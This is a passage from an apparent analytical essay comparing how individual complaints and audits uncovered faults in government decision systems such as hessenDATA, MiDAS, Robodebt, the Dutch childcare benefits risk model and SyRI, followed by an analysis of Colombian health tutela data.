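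The court ruled on what the two laws permitted. It said that a high error rate, a risk of discrimination and links that are hard to retrace all make an intrusion more serious, but it did not measure any of them in hessenDATA. It also held that features the police did not yet have could count against the law, because the law would have allowed them. This kind of review is a good way to find a fault in a statute early, but it cannot show whether the program has linked the wrong two people.

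The best evidence of how the police actually used hessenDATA came from Hesse's data protection commissioner. He told the court that he had concluded from his own inspections that they were using it in broad projects not tied to a particular investigation. The police had consulted him several times in 2019 about general orders, and had apparently relied on those orders ever since. People could ask what the source databases held about them, but not what the analysis had produced.

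He also said that he had no power to restrict the processing, even temporarily. European data protection authorities can often do that, but policing has its own rules. His access had let him find problems that outsiders could not see, and the constitutional complaint brought his findings before a court that could act on them. I think the audit and the complaint together explain more of the result than either would alone.

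### The complaints that followed

Germany's data protection authorities soon told other police forces and the intelligence services to observe the ruling, in DSK's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023). Hesse amended its law in June 2023, and Singelnstein then challenged the amended version in a second complaint. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, gave the court an expert opinion in that case, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx's *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (27 March 2026). One chapter covers whether anyone can check and audit the system, so the court may examine the software more closely than it did in the first case.

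A complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia, whose police also used Gotham, ended without a judgment. GFF filed it in October 2022, before the court had ruled on Hesse. The state extensively amended its law in late 2025, and in February 2026, more than three years after the filing, the court declined to take up the complaint, according to GFF. The pending case may have contributed to the amendments, as may the ruling on Hesse, but it is hard to tell without a judgment.

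In July 2025 Moini, a GFF lawyer, brought another complaint against Bavaria's police law on behalf of eight people (*Verfassungsbeschwerde*, 2025). Bavarian police had used VeRA, the state's version of the program, in about 100 cases by May 2025, according to the broadcaster DW. The federal government has also drafted laws that would give similar powers to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. GFF (2026) objects that one of the drafts has no rules to protect highly sensitive police data from errors, leaks or misuse, and would let the police pass data to private companies to train AI.

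The German complaints challenge statutes, and each ruling binds every public authority. But each state writes its own law, so someone has to challenge the next one. GFF has the lawyers to do this repeatedly. Without such an organisation, the low bar for admission would be much less useful, because individuals have little reason to spend years litigating over a search they only suspect took place.

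### An inspection in Buenos Aires

In the cases discussed so far, complaints exposed faults in statutes and errors in single decisions, mostly missing letters. A judge in Buenos Aires examined the inner workings of a system, which no judge in those cases had done.

The city introduced live facial recognition in April 2019. Cameras in streets and underground stations compared passers-by with a national list of about 40,000 wanted people. The victim of a false match notices it. Police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days that year because somebody had entered his identity number in the list instead of a namesake's. The software had recognised him correctly, but the record was wrong. Everyone else who walked past the cameras had no reason to think anything had happened.

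A digital rights group, the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino, filed a collective amparo, the Argentine relative of the tutela, without having to find a person whom the system had wronged. The judge ordered an inspection of the city's systems and suspended the facial recognition programme in April 2022. The inspection showed that the city had asked the national identity registry, which holds the photographs and fingerprints of the whole population, for people's data more than nine million times. A search for 40,000 fugitives could not explain that number. The city said it had also requested data for other purposes. Experts also found that the system included about 15,000 people who were not on the wanted list.

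One person's complaint about one arrest could not have revealed any of this, and the city had not volunteered it. The court did the work of an auditor and had the power to enter the building. The collective amparo mattered mainly because it gave a judge a reason to use that power.

A second judge ruled in September 2022 that the city had deployed the system unconstitutionally because the legally required oversight was not in place. The appeal court upheld this in April 2023 and made any restart conditional on that oversight and on a test of whether the software works differently for people with different personal characteristics. The inspection had revealed whose data the city collected and whom it was looking for, but in these rulings the courts did not measure how often the cameras misidentified people.

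## Systems that both complainants and auditors examined

In Buenos Aires, the same court heard the complaint and inspected the system. More often, complainants and auditors work separately, so the findings of each can be dated. Systems for detecting welfare fraud or overpayment failed badly in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, and all three failures led to a long record of appeals, audits and inquiries. Most of the individual cases were ordinary appeals against a debt or penalty rather than constitutional complaints, so they are only indirect evidence about procedures like the tutela.

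### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). MiDAS paid benefits and also decided whether recipients had committed fraud. It used fixed rules, one of which spread a worker's earnings evenly over a calendar quarter. A man who lost his job halfway through the quarter and truthfully reported no income afterwards therefore appeared to be hiding wages. The software then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer opened, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding.

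The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes the case of Grant Bauserman, who drew unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had been ineligible, had intentionally misled it, and owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website. The agency forwarded the protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back, and in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. On 30 September, almost ten months after accusing him, it accepted that he had been eligible and had not misled anyone. It declared its earlier findings "null and void" and returned the money without any judge having asked why MiDAS accused him.

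Many other people did reach a judge. The Michigan Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016), released on 5 February 2016, recorded the outcomes of their hearings. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld the agency in 8% of the misrepresentation cases and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. In cases that did not involve fraud, they sided with the agency 21% of the time. FOX 17 (2016) also reports that a second audit, in April 2016, found that the agency had to explain its fraud accusations better to the people it accused.

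The first audit took much of its evidence about fraud findings from complaints. Each judge had seen a few bad cases, and the auditors added them up and published the total. The agency could have calculated the same total at any time, and it would have found a 92% failure rate at hearings hard to dismiss.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of them, all flagged without any human involvement, and found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. These cases weren't a random sample, so the 93% may not apply to the other 31,206. A fuller count in 2017 put the error rate at 85% for fully automated findings and 44% for those in which staff had played some part.

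The 92% from the hearings is close to the 93% from the first review. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, by contrast, the court sent back about three quarters of appealed decisions, while the true error rate could have been almost anything above 6%. Cases that reach a court differ from those that don't, but this selection bias matters less when nearly every decision is wrong, because the appealed cases cannot be much worse than the others. The match between the 92% and the 93% is still partly luck, because a judge who dismisses or returns a case has not necessarily found that there was no fraud, and the two figures cover different sets of people.

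### What stopped the automated findings in August 2015

The agency told Michigan Public that it had not used the automated system to issue fraud findings since August 2015, and that trained staff now investigated every case. It gave no reason for the change.

The published audit cannot have caused the automated findings to stop, because it came out six months later. Bauserman's lawsuit cannot have caused this either, because it was filed in September 2015, after the findings had stopped. The filing date follows from the six-month legal deadline and a 2019 ruling by the state's Supreme Court, which limited the case to people from whom the agency had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015.

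Earlier that year, in April, the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases, by the auditors' count. In the same month, a union and several claimants brought a federal lawsuit over the fraud findings. Journalists were also reporting on people whom the agency had falsely accused. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* credits years of public criticism for the changes in 2015, which is plausible but does not single out the backlog, the lawsuit or the reporting. The auditors may also have contributed, since their figures run through the summer of 2015 and they may have raised the problem with the agency during the audit.

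The most likely explanation is that complaints accumulated until the system became too expensive to run. Every fraud finding that reached a hearing required a judge and sometimes a lawyer, and the agency nearly always lost. If that is right, the complaints worked because they were numerous and expensive to handle, and they would have worked even if nobody at the agency understood the fault in the earnings rule.

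### A constitutional claim that compensated 3,000 people

Bauserman's suit was a constitutional claim, but it was much slower than a tutela. He and two others argued that the agency had taken their property without due process, which Michigan's constitution forbids. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2017 because it was filed too late, and the Michigan Supreme Court revived most of it two years later.

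In July 2022 four of the seven justices held that people can claim damages from the state for violating its constitution, except where the constitution assigns enforcement of the right to another branch of government or where another branch already offers an adequate remedy. The second exception resembles the subsidiarity rule for tutelas. The agency had argued that people could use the ordinary benefit appeal, but the majority replied that the plaintiffs were challenging the use of MiDAS to take their property, which a benefit appeal could not make up for. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create this right to damages. The third objected that the majority had replaced the existing legal test without being asked to by the plaintiffs, and would have refused damages under the old test.

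The justices ruled on whether the plaintiffs could sue if their account was true, without deciding whether it was. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, so the case ended without a judgment on how MiDAS worked. According to the State of Michigan, the mediator had detailed records of how many people the system had affected, how much the agency had taken and how much it had already refunded. The case therefore helped establish the extent of the harm through negotiation rather than a ruling.

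A court approved the settlement in January 2024. According to Carr, it covered about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people whom the system had wrongly accused. It excluded people from whom the agency had first taken money before a cut-off date in March 2015, and they may have suffered longest.

### How Robodebt turned a year's wages into a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on simple arithmetic. Welfare recipients who work part-time report their income every fortnight, and their benefit depends on what they earned in that fortnight. But employers report income to the tax office for longer periods. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, Kyrou (2024) explains that the scheme divided the tax office figures into equal fortnightly amounts and compared these with what the person had reported.

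Suppose a casual shop worker has the same employer for a year of 26 fortnights. In the first 13 she gets no shifts and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. In the last 13 she earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims no benefit. She earns 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000 for the year, which averaging treats as A$1,000 in every fortnight.

Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. With an income of A$1,000, she would have been entitled to only 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50. The software therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights without work, or A$5,850 in total, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The scheme also added a 10% "recovery fee", which brings the demand to A$6,435.

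Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but people on benefits often have irregular work. Before Robodebt, officials used data matching to pick out the most suspicious files, then investigated each one and could ask the employer for records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The department tested the process on 2,600 people in 2015, and about 60% did not respond.

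### What the department knew before anyone complained

A royal commission, one of Australia's most powerful forms of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes what officials knew at the start. The Department of Human Services ran the payments and wanted the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the legislation. In 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that debts based on averaged income might not be consistent with the law. That year, Human Services found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount its staff worked out by hand.

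That calculation was in effect a quality review, and it revealed the fault before the scheme existed. The Royal Commission concluded that officials then removed any explicit reference to averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet. Robodebt began in July 2015 as a partly manual programme, and the online version followed a year later.

The people with the power to correct Robodebt already knew a good deal about its problems, and some of them were trying not to learn more. A complaint or an audit therefore had to force them to stop, which was harder than revealing a failure.

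### The 545 tribunal decisions

Someone who disputed a Robodebt demand could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reconsidered federal decisions afresh. Its first tier heard welfare cases in private, normally with only the applicant present, and did not publish its rulings. In 2016 its members began to set aside debts calculated by averaging income.

On 8 March 2017 one of them, the law professor Terry Carney, held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He had asked the department to address specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered. He told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the power to obtain.

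Carney ruled the same way four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times. The department's lawyers found no legal error in his March ruling and did not appeal. The official in charge of appeals admitted years later that she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

The decision not to appeal had a large effect because an appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which usually published its decisions. In May 2018 a department lawyer advised against appealing another loss, since an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. Kyrou quotes this advice from the Royal Commission's report. The department complied with individual rulings as far as was convenient and continued to average other people's income. It justified this by pointing out that not every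 tribunal member rejected the method, but it did not tell members about the rulings against averaging.

Published counts of those rulings differ. Some accounts give 220, and the minister Bill Shorten told Parliament there were 424, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The best figure is 431 for the years 2016 to 2022, from the Royal Commission's own report, as cited by Kyrou. It includes every decision in which the tribunal doubted a debt because of averaging. Only some of those decisions held that averaging was unlawful, which may explain the lower counts. The tribunal accepted averaging in about 114 other decisions, but the commissioner found that these did not consider the relevant law as Carney had, according to the Canberra Times.

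That makes about 545 decisions in total, and the department lost 79% of them. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims, so about 0.11% of them, or one in 900, obtained a tribunal decision on averaging. As a share of the roughly 470,000 debts that the government agreed in 2020 to refund or cancel, the figure is 0.12%. Both figures understate how many people complained, because others complained only to the department, gave up, or had their debts reduced before a hearing.

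So many people were affected that even this low claim rate produced hundreds of cases. The fault therefore came before the tribunal many times, and most of the members who considered averaging recognised it. The process failed at the last step of the detection model, which requires someone able to correct the system to act on the finding. Another 500 successful appeals would probably not have changed that while the rulings stayed private.

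### An ombudsman misled

The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation into the scheme in January 2017, after many complaints and press reports. On 19 February his office asked Social Services about the legal basis for averaging. Staff drafted a reply that included the unfavourable 2014 advice, but a senior official withheld it, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary. Social Services sent only new advice, written in January, which defended averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that this advice was wrong and that its author probably knew it.

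The ombudsman's office then noticed a reference to legislative change in a document from Human Services, and asked again. On 1 March it received both pieces of advice, along with a false claim that officials had since changed the process to deal with the legal concerns.

The ombudsman had the evidence more than a month before he reported in April 2017. Carney ruled a week after the ombudsman received it, but the ruling was not published. The ombudsman's report rightly criticised poor planning and unclear communication, but on legality it relied heavily on a letter from the head of Social Services, who said, without having checked, that he was satisfied the scheme complied with the law. Both departments later cited the report to defend Robodebt, so for two years the main outside examination helped to keep the scheme going.

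The ombudsman's follow-up in 2019 went no better. His draft had a section on whether the scheme was lawful, but he removed it after the head of Human Services told him that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that his comments might influence a pending court case. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised her department that the person suing had good prospects of winning, but nobody told the ombudsman before he published.

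The department also paid the consultancy PwC to review the scheme in 2017. The Royal Commission found that the head of Human Services at the time stopped PwC from finalising and delivering a damaging report. An auditor's main advantage over a complainant is access, but in these cases the auditors depended on the goodwill of the people they were examining.

### Two court cases in 2019

On 4 February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, asked the Federal Court to review her alleged debt. Five days later the department recalculated the debt and eventually reduced it to zero, so the case could end as moot without a ruling on averaging. Legal Aid brought a second case in June for Deanna Amato, and the government tried to avoid a ruling in that case too.

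This time the tactic gained the department only a few months. The legal advice it had needed to defend the first case led it to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on court cases, whose opinion arrived on 24 September. In October another lawyer advised that the government had no "properly arguable defence" against Amato. The minister announced on 19 November that the department would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. On 27 November the Federal Court, with the government's consent, declared Amato's debt unlawful.

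Averaging continued for 32 months after Carney's first ruling but for less than ten months after Masterton went to court, though the legal argument was much the same. The Federal Court sits in public and can bind the government in later cases, and Masterton and Amato had lawyers who were looking for a test case. The first success came without a judgment, because the prospect of one was enough to make the department ask a question it had avoided for four years.

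The New Daily (2023) reports that the government agreed in 2020 to a A$1.2 billion settlement, mostly refunds and cancelled debts, with A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after the Royal Commission showed how much officials knew. The inquiry came too late to prevent the harm, but it helped people recover more money.

The Royal Commission also established the extent and cost of the failure. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the government had expected the scheme to save A$4.77 billion. It saved about A$406 million and spent A$971 million running the scheme and winding it up.

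### What carries over to constitutional complaints

The Royal Commission concluded that people's right to have their own cases reviewed "could make no impression" on a failure of this kind. This is fair as a description of the tribunal but too strong for individual cases in general, since the cases Masterton and Amato brought as individuals did have an effect.

Like tutelas, the first-tier appeals were informal and did not require a lawyer, and a win normally helped only the person who had brought the case. A tutela judge in Colombia could just as easily cancel one averaged debt after another while the agency kept using the same formula.

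There are also differences, not all of which favour the tutela. Every tutela goes to the Constitutional Court, so someone there could notice that hundreds of judges were rejecting the same calculation, although the court reviews very few cases. A Colombian agency that ignores an order also risks contempt. But subsidiarity would probably have kept Robodebt out of a tutela court, because the tribunal offered a cheap remedy that could cancel the whole debt. A judge would have had to look beyond the single debt to see why that remedy was inadequate.

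Tribunal members could also reconsider the facts and the law in full, and had more than ten days to do it. Carney needed time to ask the department legal questions and wait for its reply. A judge with less time might have accepted the averaged figure or ordered the department to answer the woman's letter.

### Dutch parents who kept losing

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal began with a strict rule. The tax administration gave working parents an advance towards the cost of childcare, and the parents paid part of the cost themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their share, officials often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 might have to repay all €10,000.

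Software made some parents much more likely to come under suspicion. From 2013 a self-learning risk model, unlike MiDAS or Robodebt, scored applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, and stopped their payments before establishing that any of them had done anything wrong.

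Parents appealed for years and mostly lost. The highest court in these cases, the judicial division of the Council of State, held that the law required full repayment, and lower courts generally followed it. Parents also had to argue from incomplete files, because the tax administration did not always give judges all the relevant documents. The Council changed its position on 23 October 2019 and held that officials could take the circumstances into account. It later acknowledged that it should have changed its position sooner. The law had not changed, so the earlier appeals failed because judges did not recognise a fault that was present in the cases they heard.

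More complaints would not have helped. Under the detection model, even a claim rate of 50% detects almost no faults if the probability that a judge recognises the fault is close to zero. A court that has repeatedly approved a rule may also be less likely to detect a fault in it than a court that has never seen it, since each complaint it rejects reinforces the precedent.

The National Ombudsman found the fault much earlier, at least for one group. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, had noticed that many clients of the same childminding agency were losing their benefits in the same way. In August 2017 the ombudsman reported that the tax administration had treated about 230 of these families unfairly, and recommended compensation. The tax administration did not follow this advice for years. One of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, had reached a similar conclusion in an internal memo in March 2017, but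 her superiors did not act on it.

Different bodies established the other faults. In November 2019 a committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner found institutional bias in how officials had treated the families. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax administration had used nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way, and later fined it €2.75 million. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported on the failures of ministers, officials, Parliament and the courts. The government resigned a month later and started paying €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim.

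An individual appeal could hardly have exposed the use of nationality. Parents received letters about missing receipts, with no mention of a risk score. An appeal judge who found a family's paperwork incomplete had no reason to ask why that family had been selected for review. The data protection authority could inspect the system directly and compare the data it held with what the law allowed.

### SyRI, a system the court could not inspect

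SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government program that combined data from different agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. It produced risk reports on people in selected neighbourhoods, most of whom would never learn that it had analysed their data.

Oversight bodies objected before the government used the system. In 2014 the advisory division of the Council of State criticised the draft rules because the list of permitted data was so long that it excluded hardly any personal information. The data protection authority also had concerns. Neither body could block the rules, and the government brought them into force.

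Several civil society organisations sued in 2018, and a trade union and two well-known writers supported them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Dutch courts may not test an act of parliament against the Dutch constitution, but they can test it against treaties, so the case was about as close to a constitutional complaint as Dutch law allows.

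The state had refused to disclose the risk model or the indicators it used, arguing that people could then adapt their behaviour. The judges therefore could not tell whether SyRI worked or whether it discriminated, and they counted this against the state. They held that legislation allowing such a large intrusion had to make the system transparent enough for somebody to check, and that this legislation did not. A court in Arkansas also struck down a method without ruling on its calculations, and the German court did much the same with the police data laws.

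The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The ruling protected everyone, including people who did not know the program existed, but they could not learn from it whether the system had ever flagged them wrongly. There was nobody to compensate because no court had identified a victim.

### The order of events

| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Childcare benefits | SyRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | October 2013 | July 2015 | 2013 (risk model) | 2014 |
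| First successful individual challenge | By mid-2015 | 2016 | October 2019 (full repayment rule) | None |
| First audit or ombudsman report | February 2016 | April 2017 | August 2017 | 2014 (advice on draft rules) |
| First public finding of the central fault | February 2016, state auditor | November 2019, Federal Court | August 2017, ombudsman, for one group | February 2020, district court |
| End of the practice | August 2015 | November 2019 | October 2019 (full repayment rule) | 2020 |
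| Compensation | Agreed 2022, approved 2024 | Agreed 2020, increased 2025 | From 2020 | None |

In Michigan and Australia, individual challenges succeeded before any audit appeared, but in the Netherlands an audit came first. The order depended mostly on the legal question judges faced, and little on how many people complained. An administrative judge in Michigan only had to decide whether the agency had any evidence of fraud, and usually it had none. Dutch judges had to reconsider a statutory interpretation that the country's highest administrative court had already approved.

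Audits and inquiries, and to a lesser extent the Michigan settlement, established how far the harm extended. But no published audit ended the practice by itself in any of the four systems. The Dutch ombudsman was right in 2017, but the tax administration could disregard him. Courts stopped SyRI and the full repayment rule, and the threat of a judgment stopped Robodebt. In Michigan, the volume of appeals probably helped end the practice.

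These cases are all well-known scandals that someone eventually exposed, so they cannot show how often complaints and audits both miss a fault. They also affected very large numbers of people, which makes complaints look more effective at detecting faults than they would for an error that harms a hundred people.

In the scores below, tribunal appeals and lawsuits count as complaints, and reviews by ombudsmen, official advisers, inquiries and the agencies themselves count as audits. Times run from the launch dates above.

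| System and channel | Fault found? | How soon? | Extent known? | System corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, complaints | Yes, in single cases | Under two years | Partly, in settlement talks | Probably contributed |
| MiDAS, audits | Yes | 28 months | Yes, from the agency's review | Practice had already ended |
| Robodebt, complaints | Yes | 20 months to Carney's ruling | No | Not by the tribunal; yes through two lawsuits |
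| Robodebt, audits | Internally before launch; the ombudsman missed the illegality | Royal Commission after eight years | Yes, in 2023 | No |
| Childcare benefits, complaints | Only the repayment rule | Over six years | No | Yes, for that rule |
| Childcare benefits, audits | Yes, including the use of nationality | About four years for one group, seven for nationality | Yes, gradually | Partly, with political pressure |
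| SyRI, complaints | In the law, not the model | Six years | No | Yes, for everyone |
| SyRI, audits | In the draft rules | Before launch | No | No |

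## How many people complain and which cases are missing

Colombians filed 923,397 tutelas in 2025, about 17 for every 1,000 inhabitants. Of these, 312,570 (34%) were about health care, according to the health ministry's yearly report, *Informe de tutelas por vulneración del derecho a la salud* (Ministerio de Salud y Protección Social, 2026). *Use of Tutela to Access Health Increases in Colombia* (Thompson, 2026) cites the national ombudsman's figure of about 265,000 health tutelas for 2024. With so many complaints, some very probably involve faulty software, but the official figures cannot show how many.

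The ministry does not analyse the other 610,827 tutelas, which include disputes over Sisbén scores and traffic fines. Its report is still a useful example of how to analyse complaints in bulk and how such analysis can go wrong.

### What a rising number of complaints means

The ministry counts health tutelas because the Constitutional Court ordered it to in 2008. If the number does not fall, the ministry has to explain why. The court reasoned that good health policy should lead to fewer tutelas and bad policy to more.

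The figures since then fit that reasoning poorly. The ministry's long-run series counts only tutelas against bodies in the general health system, so its totals are a little lower. They rose from 24,843 in 2000 to 207,368 in 2019, fell to 92,506 in 2021, and reached 291,143 in 2025. Better health care surely does not explain the fall during the pandemic. People probably put off treatment or found it harder to file, and the ministry had also failed to send the court four months of data for 2020.

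Part of the recent rise in filings may reflect a higher claim rate rather than more wrong decisions. The Ministerio de Salud y Protección Social suspects that filing has become easier, because websites offer templates and step-by-step guides and people share advice on social media. In 2025 there were 7.69 health tutelas for every 1,000 people treated, but this is not a claim rate, because nobody knows how many of those people the system had wronged.

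Chatbots could make filing even easier, since they can fit a person's own facts into the standard form. The ministry does not mention chatbots among its explanations. Its data do not record who drafted each complaint, so they cannot show whether chatbots now write many filings.

### The share that succeeds

Thompson reports that, by the ombudsman's count, judges granted 74.3% of health tutelas. The ministry's figures are higher, with 80% granted in full and another 9% in part. Most of the difference comes from records the ministry deleted before counting. It started with 452,191 records and deleted a fifth of them: 83,830 in which the judge had found no violation and 6,673 in which the judge had declared the tutela inadmissible. If each refused tutela generated as many records as the others did, restoring the deleted records would lower the ministry's success rate to about 72%, close to the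 ombudsman's figure.

The same deletions also undermine the ministry's inference that most people were content with the first ruling. The ministry based this on finding no appeal in 85% of the tutelas in its database, but most of the complainants left in the database had won, so they had nothing to appeal. The Board of Veterans' Appeals made a similar mistake when it cited the number of unappealed decisions as a sign of quality.

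Each year, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court receives roughly 5,000 constitutional complaints and upholds only 1–2% of them, while Spain's Constitutional Court receives roughly 8,000 amparo complaints and admits only a few percent. Relative to population, Colombians file nearly 300 times as often as Germans and about 100 times as often as Spaniards. A tutela judge is usually the first judge to hear a dispute, while the German and Spanish courts mostly hear people who have already lost elsewhere, so the higher Colombian rate does not mean that Colombian complaints are much better founded. A German with a wrong welfare decision would normally go to a social court, and if that court corrected it, the case would never appear in the constitutional statistics.

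Colombia's Constitutional Court probably reviews well below 1% of tutelas. Rama Judicial recorded 1,893 cases of all kinds arriving in the offices of the court's justices in 2022, although some offices reported for only part of the year. People filed more than 156,000 health tutelas that year. Even if all 1,893 cases had been tutelas chosen for review, they would equal 1.2% of the health tutelas, and the court also chooses from tutelas on every other subject.

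### How the health ministry reads the files

The Constitutional Court's database has eight fields for each health tutela: the file number, the date, the complainant, the defendant, the judges at first and second instance, and their two decisions. None records whether software was involved. The defendant's name is free text, with misspellings and outdated names, so the ministry classifies defendants by rules, searching for known organisations and for words such as "EPS", the abbreviation for a health insurer. The ministry has asked for access to Pretoria, a tool that the court uses to classify tutela files, to work with more variables.

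To learn more about the cases, the ministry draws a simple random sample, and trained staff read each file. The size of the sample comes from a standard formula:

n = Z²pqN / ((N − 1)e² + Z²pq)

N is the number of health tutelas, 312,570, and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The margin of error, e, is 10 percentage points. The share of files with the feature the ministry wants to measure is p, and q is 1 − p. The ministry sets p at 0.5 because that gives the largest sample. The formula gives a sample of 96 files.

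The staff record 28 variables for each file. These cover the parties, the complainant's home region and ethnicity, the legal problem and its cause, what the person asked for, the length of any delay, the insurer's reason for refusing, and what each judge decided. In describing the variables, the ministry doesn't mention software or whether the complainant had a lawyer.

A sample of 96 files is far too small to study rare problems. If software faults caused 1% of health tutelas, they would account for more than 3,000 cases a year, but the sample would contain only about one on average and would have a 38% chance of containing none. Estimating a 1% share to within half a percentage point requires about 1,500 files.

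The sample also had gaps. It came mostly from the first eight months of the year, the court's file system caused problems, and some files were incomplete. Only 23% of the sample's complainants belonged to the subsidised insurance scheme for people with low incomes, compared with 46% in the ministry's larger database. The two sources cover slightly different cases, but chance would very rarely produce such a large difference with 96 files. The sample may well have missed many poorer complainants.

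The larger database comes from the defendants. Under a 2025 rule, insurers, hospitals, local governments and the prison service have to report the tutelas against them every six months, using fixed categories. After the ministry removed duplicates and refused cases, 274,510 tutelas by 228,362 people remained. The database covers far more cases than the sample, but the defendants classify the complaints themselves.

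Their classification appears unreliable. In 2024, about 41% of the legal problems they reported concerned care that the public plan already covered but that patients had not received in time. In 2025, this category rose to 65%, while four others that had made up 22% of the total fell to zero. The staff who filled in the reports had probably begun to sort the same kinds of complaint differently, since people are unlikely to have stopped having all four kinds of problem in the same year.

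Two of the categories come close to describing software problems. The first, with 4,356 problems (1.4% of the total), covers insurers that fail to check their members' data, which causes errors in the national database of insured people and delays registrations and transfers. The second covers treatments that the doctor did not prescribe through MIPRES, the online tool for prescribing treatment outside the standard plan. It has 11,413 cases, or 3.3% of the recorded causes. The doctor may have forgotten, thought the treatment unnecessary, or found that the tool would not accept it. All of these cases get the same code, so a fault in MIPRES could not be identified from these figures.

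Adapting this exercise to government algorithms would take only a few more variables: whether software made or shaped the decision, which system, whether the complainant disputed the data or the rule, and whether the judge examined either. Independent readers should record these, because an agency has little reason to report that its own software was at fault. Reading 1,500 files a year is a lot of work, but not much for a country that receives more than 900,000 tutelas. If several families had filed tutelas over outdated Sisbén scores like the one in Bello, readers who recorded the cause could have noticed the pattern.

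### Who gets as far as a judge

Even if every complaint were coded perfectly, the data would cover only the complaints that people file. In disputes over software, selection bias builds up in stages, because a person has to know that the authority used software, recognise a wrong, file a complaint, have it admitted, and obtain evidence.

People can complain without knowing about the software, but the judge may then examine the wrong issue, as happened when the Dutch parents argued about receipts.

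The large number of health tutelas is poor evidence that people would also complain about errors they cannot see. Most of the health problems in the ministry's database are delays, such as a medicine that fails to arrive, which patients easily notice. A welfare score that is one step too high looks like any other score, so the person it affects has little reason to suspect an error.

Few people dispute a record even where doing so is easy. Stewart (2026) estimates in *Beyond Explanation* that there are about 8 million disputes over US credit reports a year among 200 million consumers, or 4%. Under European data protection law, only 2 to 5 people in 1,000 ask to see their own data each year. These rates include people with nothing to complain about, so the rate among people with a wrong record could be much higher.

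Whether Colombians file also depends on where they live. The ministry recorded 13.6 health tutelas per 1,000 inhabitants in the department of Risaralda in 2025 and 1.2 in La Guajira. The national average was 5.2. Thompson reports that the ombudsman found the lowest rates in very poor departments, such as La Guajira, Vichada and Chocó, and attributed them to greater barriers, not better conditions.

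The differences between insurers are larger still. Anas Wayuu, an insurer whose members are mostly indigenous, reported 25 tutelas from about 300,000 members. Nueva EPS, the largest insurer, had about 90 times as many per member. Anas Wayuu may serve its members unusually well, its members may rarely reach a judge, or it may report its tutelas incompletely. The figures fit all three explanations, but an official who saw only the number of complaints would probably choose the first.

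Poverty does not always keep people away from court. The department of Arauca had 12.9 health tutelas per 1,000 inhabitants, and the ministry lists it among the departments where the largest shares of complainants are poor. According to the ombudsman, people in prison, another disadvantaged group, have the highest rates of all. Perhaps this is because they learn from one another how to complain.

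The ministry also matched complainants with Sisbén to estimate their income. Of the 228,362 people, 44% were in the two poor groups, A and B, 17% were vulnerable, and 8% were neither poor nor vulnerable. The remaining 31% had no match. Poor people clearly do use the tutela, but these shares do not show that they complain as readily as others, because the ministry does not know how many people in each group were wronged. Only 79 complainants are recorded as homeless, which makes them one of the smallest groups in the database. Manuela and Francisco would have been in this group if they had complained about health care.

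Admission is a minor obstacle in health cases. The inadmissible tutelas that the ministry removed made up only 1.5% of its records. But in the speeding cases from Arjona, two women whose rights the town had violated lost on grounds of subsidiarity. The health figures are therefore a poor basis for estimating how many complaints about fines or welfare scores would be admitted.

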